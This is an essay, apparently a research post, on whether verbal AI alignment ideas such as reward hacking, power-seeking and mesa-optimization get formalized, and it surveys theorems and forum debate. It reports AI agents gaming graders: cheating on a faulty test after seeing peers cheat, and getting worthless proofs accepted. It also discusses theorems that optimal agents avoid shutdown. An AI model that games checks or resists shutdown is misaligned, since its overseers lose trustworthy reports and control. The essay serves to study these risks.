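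The critic was not persuaded, and wrote that science is working as intended when an experiment rules out a theory, whereas someone who only proves theorems may never find out that the theorems describe nothing real. The critic added that aysja had conflated philosophy and mathematics, and that most of the examples were thought experiments that later scientists refined by closely studying real experiments.

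The critic is right about selection, but that is only a reason to think the rate is unknown. The critic went further and claimed that research without experiments has failed "universally", which would also need a count to support it.

The argument about unused mathematics also concerns how often mathematical structures find a scientific use, which is a different rate from how often informal theories are formalized. Suppose mathematicians have invented 10,000 structures, scientists have 100 verbal theories, and 80 of those theories are eventually formalized, each with a different structure. Then 80 per cent of the theories are formalized, although more than 99 per cent of the structures are never used. The critic's point should therefore be a greater worry for someone who starts with a beautiful structure and hopes it fits something than for someone who starts with a verbal theory that already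 works and looks for mathematics to fit it.

aysja makes a good argument for the value of rare successes. If one approach succeeds once in 100 attempts and each success is worth 1,000 units, it yields an average of 10 units per attempt. An approach that succeeds half the time, with successes worth 10 units, yields only 5. But the rate still matters, because at one success in 500 attempts the first approach would yield just 2 units. We also judge what a typical success is worth from the successes we remember, which are probably the most valuable ones, so selection biases the values in aysja's calculation as well as the rates.

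An experimenter usually finds out within months that an idea was wrong and can publish that, but a theory that makes no checkable predictions can occupy people for decades, as parts of Hull's system did. Alex_Altair pointed out that even more work is lost before it becomes a theorem, and wrote that after more than three years he had no theory ready to check. Such attempts leave hardly any trace in journals, so even a careful historian would undercount them.

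People can also misremember the successes they cite. Alex_Altair had written that Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation so that people could build better computers. A member called gjm doubted this, and another, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. If so, Turing's theory was pure mathematics that turned out to be useful, the kind of lucky find the critic had warned against generalizing from.

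Mateusz Bagiński, who was sympathetic to the original post, raised the question of the reference class most clearly. A theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before computers existed, or like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to simulate or observe much of the behaviour. His example was the scaling rule for metabolic rate, which biologists noticed before anyone derived it from the branching of blood vessels. Bagiński thought nobody could yet tell which class was right.

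People can change their minds about which fields resemble physics without any new count of how often theories are formalized. The critic had quoted an old exchange in which Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalize, and that people who study happiness or start-up companies make more progress by experimenting. Ngo then joined the thread and said his position had changed dramatically. He now thought we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

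## What to expect of informal frameworks in AI alignment

In 2018, Ngo doubted that anyone would find a compact mathematical theory of intelligence, though he now wants to treat ethics and sociology more like physics. Alignment researchers still argue about whether such a theory is possible, because most of their frameworks started as verbal arguments about what intelligent systems will do. Those arguments may be early sketches of a mathematical theory if intelligence follows simple laws, but otherwise they may have to remain verbal.

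### Momentum or fitness

Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists define momentum as mass times velocity and can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because the equation would have to cover the animal's whole body, its genes and its environment. Ngo thought that many people who worried about AI assumed intelligence was like momentum, and he called this assumption "realism about rationality". People who make it tend to expect an ideal theory of decision-making, for example. Ngo expected intelligence to be more like fitness, mainly because human brains, animal brains and neural networks are all messy.

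Some of the people who replied thought fitness was a strange example of something that resists mathematics. If a gene variant has frequency p, and its carriers leave w times as many offspring as everyone else, then in the simplest case

new p = p × w / (p × w + 1 − p)

If a variant has a frequency p of 0.1 and a relative fitness w of 1.1, its frequency rises to about 0.109 in one generation. Biologists can find w by counting offspring, and they have built further theory on fitness. For example, an animal that gives up one offspring to help a full sister will spread its genes if she has more than two extra offspring as a result. These models are useful even though they assume things that are false of most species, such as that generations never overlap.

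Even if nobody can write an equation for what makes a system intelligent, there may be good mathematics about the consequences of intelligence. That would be enough for many purposes in alignment.

A more sceptical reply was that people can't build much on an imprecise theory. Programmers can write x + y without thinking about the circuits that do the adding, because the answer is almost always right, and they have built search engines on many such layers. An imprecise theory supports only short inferences, such as from natural selection to the warning that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. The sceptic doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be precise enough to support many layers, but thought that imprecise concepts about existing AI systems could still be useful, because researchers can apply them directly. A defender answered that people who secure computers don't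 need exact predictions either, only an argument that rests on a few very likely assumptions. But those assumptions have to be true of the system that somebody actually builds, and it's hard to make sure of that from a general theory of agents.

In a 2025 comment on Alex_Altair's post, Ngo wrote that he now held a view very close to the one he had criticized, though he would have to reread his essay to say how close. He also endorsed another member's description of the field he had in mind. It included Turing's work on computation and Pascal's on probability, but also Darwin's on evolution and Wittgenstein's on language, which are mostly in words. Someone who accepts Ngo's new view could therefore still expect much of the theory to stay informal.

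### Whether intelligence has simple principles

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), published eight years before Ngo's essay, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár looked for evidence on much the same question. They asked whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles or are a collection of special tricks. If there are simple principles, evolution should be able to make an animal cleverer by adding more of the brain it already has. That shouldn't work if there are only tricks, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book produces the numbers in the second half.

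Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be very hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. But people are much better at seeing than at long sums, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones. AI researchers had made progress both through general methods and through special tricks such as Google's ranking of web pages. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles.

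They also expected that if simple principles exist, human-level AI would come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and people might understand it well enough to build demonstrably safe systems. If no such principles exist, they expected gradual progress and black-box systems too complicated for proofs or advance control.

The evidence from deep learning is mixed. Researchers have made neural networks far more capable largely by applying fairly general learning methods with more computing power and data, but the networks are black boxes. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers can predict that more computing power will tend to improve performance, but have few theories that hold far from the conditions in which they were developed. Physicists, by contrast, use the same theory of gravity for a falling stone and for the Moon.

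Salamon and colleagues treated whether an intelligent system is simple and whether the recipe for producing it is simple as one question, but these now look like two. A simple recipe can produce a complex system. For example, the rule of natural selection fits in a sentence, but it produced organs as complex as the liver.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence can be understood in principle. Humans designed nuclear reactors with the same kind of brain they had used to chip hand axes, so there must be some regularity behind both. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that there may be no short and complete description of how ChatGPT works, but they say people discovered what fire is even though no two logs burn alike.

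This is a good reason to think that a theory of intelligence is possible, but a weaker reason to expect one that covers the systems companies are building now. A chemist can explain fire without predicting where a particular ember will land, but people who ask whether a particular AI system is safe may be asking for a prediction that specific.

### Alex_Altair's case for theory without experiments

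Alex_Altair works on agent foundations, which seeks a general mathematical theory of agents. He describes the work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians can prove theorems about things that don't exist, while scientists look for theories that explain what they have observed. He wants theorems about something real, but finds it hard to see how experiments would help.

One reason is that the agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on could be fatal. He also thinks that someone who has lived among agents for decades and talked at length with other researchers already has enough information. Chemists needed many experiments because everyday observations fit many different theories of matter, but he compares his position to that of Turing, who worked out what computers can do before anyone had built a modern one. He adds that nuclear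 physicists got their first reactions mostly right on the first try.

The main objection came from the anonymous critic, who had warned that theorems alone can't show when a theory describes nothing real. The critic thought suitable tests were already available, because humans and current AI models both behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and anyone can test a theory on them. If the theory predicts nothing about either, there's little reason to trust it about the first dangerous system. The critic also thought researchers clearly don't know how far real systems behave like agents at all.

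Alex_Altair replied that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he wants a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That is reasonable, but it means he is postponing experiments, a more modest position than thinking them irrelevant. His nuclear example doesn't help him much, because Enrico Fermi's team built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the first chain reaction in 1942. Another forum member had already tested an idea of this kind. He had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without special training, at a task based on Solomonoff induction, a formal ideal of prediction that favours simple explanations, and apparently they did. He called the connection very loose, but the test shows that researchers can start checking such ideas before they have a finished theory.

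### Reward hacking

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking in words, as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". In one famous case, an AI system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward that they actually train the system on. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and J is the total reward it can expect from following that policy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies A and B such that

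J_true(A) > J_true(B) and J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B)

Improving the proxy score by switching from A to B then makes the true result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another while being worse for the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

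Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the owner's reward and the robot's. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half the time, scores 1.5 on the owner's reward but only 0.5 on the robot's, so the proxy favors the policy that is worse for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This rules out a simplified reward that designers could safely optimize without limit.

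They also proved that other unhackable pairs always exist if the system can choose from only a finite list of policies. Four years later, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that the second theorem needs one more condition, which the original proof had used without stating. Nobody could have found such a gap in the story of the boat, because it contains no proof to check. The paper also extended the theory from faulty rewards to faulty models of the world.

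But a hackable reward may never be hacked. The definition counts any two policies that the rewards rank differently, however unlikely a system is to find them. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable partly because the robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict".

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a replacement. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. A system that optimizes the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the average journey takes 30 minutes with ordinary driving. Cars trained to raise the average speed are hacking if they block a slip road to keep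 the motorway fast and the average journey rises to 40 minutes. They aren't hacking if the average journey falls to 29 minutes, even if 20 was possible.

They derived a training method from this definition. Developers already penalize a language model for choosing different words from those the base model would choose. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that developers should instead penalize differences in how often the system visits each situation and acts in a given way there, using a particular measure of difference. This worked better in their tests across four realistic settings. Formalization was of practical use here, as it was not for Woodger.

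Researchers haven't settled on one definition of reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw's definition for its theorems, while *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds a different model, partly from economics, in which hacking arises because nobody can evaluate everything.

Experimenters mostly manage without formal definitions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites Skalse and colleagues but defines reward hacking in words, as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and an agent could pass it only by breaking an explicit rule. Any code that passed was therefore a cheat, so Vaid could identify cheating without specifying the true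 reward. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

Skalse's formal definition can't explain this difference, because neither what the tests rewarded nor what the users wanted differed between the groups. The definition establishes only that cheating was possible, which Vaid had arranged. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) argues more generally that reward hacking has a formal definition but no theory of when and why it happens, and borrows hypotheses from criminology to fill the gap.

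The term "reward hacking" covers more than one thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several mechanisms under it, from exploiting visible tests to neglecting qualities that nobody measures. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines it separately and narrowly for each test environment, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a given strategy counts. Doctors similarly agree on what counts as a case of a disease before a trial, and this seems to work well enough.

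### Power-seeking

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued informally that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Later writers developed this into the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Critics answered that this attributes human instincts to machines.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter with mathematics. They define an agent's power in a situation s as its average ability to get what it might want:

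power(s) = (1 − γ) / γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can get from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over many possible reward functions. If each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, the average reward for being off. An agent that can settle in either of two situations has a power of 2/3, because it can choose the one with the larger reward, and 2/3 is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

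The theorems then show that, for most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open. Suppose an agent can be switched off for good or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, and being off is best in only two of them. With nine rooms, it would be best in one case out of ten. This reasoning doesn't involve human instincts, so it answers the critics on that point.

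Turner and colleagues proved this for perfectly optimal policies, and left connecting these to the policies that trained systems learn for future work. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. In 2022, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extended the result to many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing some setting can redirect them towards other outcomes. But in May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the original theorems. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

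The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the theorems too, but not what people infer from them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he first objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He says money would help him with most of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he cares about other things as well.

His best objection is that the theorems' reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and there are still two rooms, the best of the ten outcomes lies in Dreamland in eight cases out of ten. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to be harmless. One can reply that a sensible agent would see the eight states as much the same,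 but then we can't predict what agents will do by counting states, as the original argument did.

Thorstad also argues that we can't infer much about the reward functions training is likely to produce from the behaviour that scores well under most possible reward functions. He is right that the theorems don't model training, but he is less convincing when he suggests that language models understand human values too well to go badly wrong. He cites GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone cancer in order to find a cure faster, but Vaid's agents had been told the rule in plain language and many of them still broke it.

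More recent work has tried better definitions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, formalizes several notions of power and three versions of the claim that some goals are useful for almost any purpose. Tarsney finds that power is, to some degree, such a goal under each notion, but proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give it. He thinks results like these are more likely to predict behaviour if AI systems get a chance at near-absolute power.

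Formalization changed the dispute without ending it. In 2008 people argued about whether machines would have instincts, and now they argue about which reward functions training produces. The new question is better because experiments can provide evidence about it. But the theorems haven't settled it, and they don't replace Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" with a number.

### Mesa-optimization

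Training searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds might itself search for actions that serve some goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in 2019, called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its goal may differ from the one the developers trained it on, even if the network behaves perfectly during training. Their usual analogy is evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception.

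The idea of mesa-optimization, that a trained network may itself search for ways to achieve a goal, has stayed largely verbal. It gave alignment researchers a useful distinction between choosing the wrong reward and choosing the right one but getting a system that pursues a different goal. But applying the idea requires saying when a network is "searching" and where its "goal" is, and researchers have no agreed way to tell either from the network's millions or billions of parameters.

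Alignment researchers have done better with a related idea, goal misgeneralization, which they can observe in an agent's behavior. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a game. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were common, then cleared the forest when moved somewhere new.

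Neither agent has to be a mesa-optimizer. The first might plan how to get keys, or it might have a habit of moving towards them. An experimenter could test this by blocking the direct path to a key and seeing whether the agent finds an unfamiliar way round. Even that would be weak evidence of planning, because a large enough set of habits can look the same. A good formal definition would specify how much flexibility counts as search, and perhaps how to find it inside the network. It could also show that there's no sharp line between search and habit.

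### When proofs become cheap

In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on for some 25 years, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the claim was that every method takes time that grows exponentially with n. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said one of its internal models had found the core algorithm without human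 input.

If AI can do this, proving theorems about agents will soon take much less work, if it doesn't already. A machine check would have forced Skalse and colleagues to state the condition missing from their second theorem. Alex_Altair might get a proof in an afternoon that would once have taken him a year.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, however, was an unusually good target because everyone already agreed on what 3-SAT was and what counted as a fast method, so they could agree that the hypothesis was false. Alignment researchers disagree about what reward hacking and power are. A proof checker would have accepted the theorem about hackability (with its missing condition restored), but it would not have revealed that the definition is stricter than anyone needs. Laidlaw and colleagues found this by comparing that definition with realistic cases.

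A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes AI agents that got a grader to accept worthless proofs of open conjectures. This is a reason for caution about letting AI systems write the definitions people will use to judge whether AI systems are safe.

Proofs that take little effort to produce may still help people choose definitions. Mathematicians improved their definition of a polyhedron by finding absurd cases like the picture frame, and Dreamland is an absurd case for a theory of power. An AI system could work out hundreds of consequences of each proposed definition, and researchers could discard the definitions with unacceptable consequences. Somebody would still have to recognize the unacceptable consequences, and for a concept like power that takes some knowledge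 of the world outside the proof.

If anyone can get a formal version of any framework on request, having one will be weaker evidence that the framework is mature. The time that past frameworks took to be formalized will also be a poorer guide to how long future ones will take, since people did all of that work by hand.

### Possible fates

The final form of an alignment framework could be informal, like that of germ theory. The signs would be that researchers keep using it in words to design experiments and safeguards, explain its exceptions in a sentence or two, and use mathematics mainly for neighbouring questions. Reward hacking looks closest to this. Hardly anyone disputes that a system can score well on a measure without doing what the measure was for, and Vaid's experiment needed nothing more precise than that. The formal work of Laidlaw and colleagues plays roughly the role that epidemic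 equations play for germ theory, since it helps people control something they already knew about.

The framework could also develop as the study of the nerve impulse did, with specialists coming to need the mathematics. A calculation would then answer a question that words can't, and measurements from one kind of experiment would predict the results of another. For power-seeking, researchers would measure something about how developers trained a system and calculate how often it will resist shutdown. Nobody can do this yet, but Omohundro's argument is less than twenty years old, and biologists took 71 years to formalize natural selection.

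Formal work can also grow while its connection to real systems weakens, as Hull's did. When that happens, theorists will probably answer each objection with a new definition, and experimenters will cite the theorems without using them. Some of this has happened in work on both power-seeking and reward hacking. More theorems would not be good evidence that the connection still holds, but a correct prediction where a rival account had failed would be.

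Finally, researchers may replace a framework before anyone formalizes it, as chemists replaced phlogiston. An early sign is that people who agree on all the facts about a system still disagree about whether the framework's main concept applies to it. Mesa-optimization seems the most likely of the three to be replaced this way. If researchers learn to read networks well enough and find no clear boundary between planning and habit, they will probably still worry about systems with the wrong goals but stop asking which networks are mesa-optimizers.
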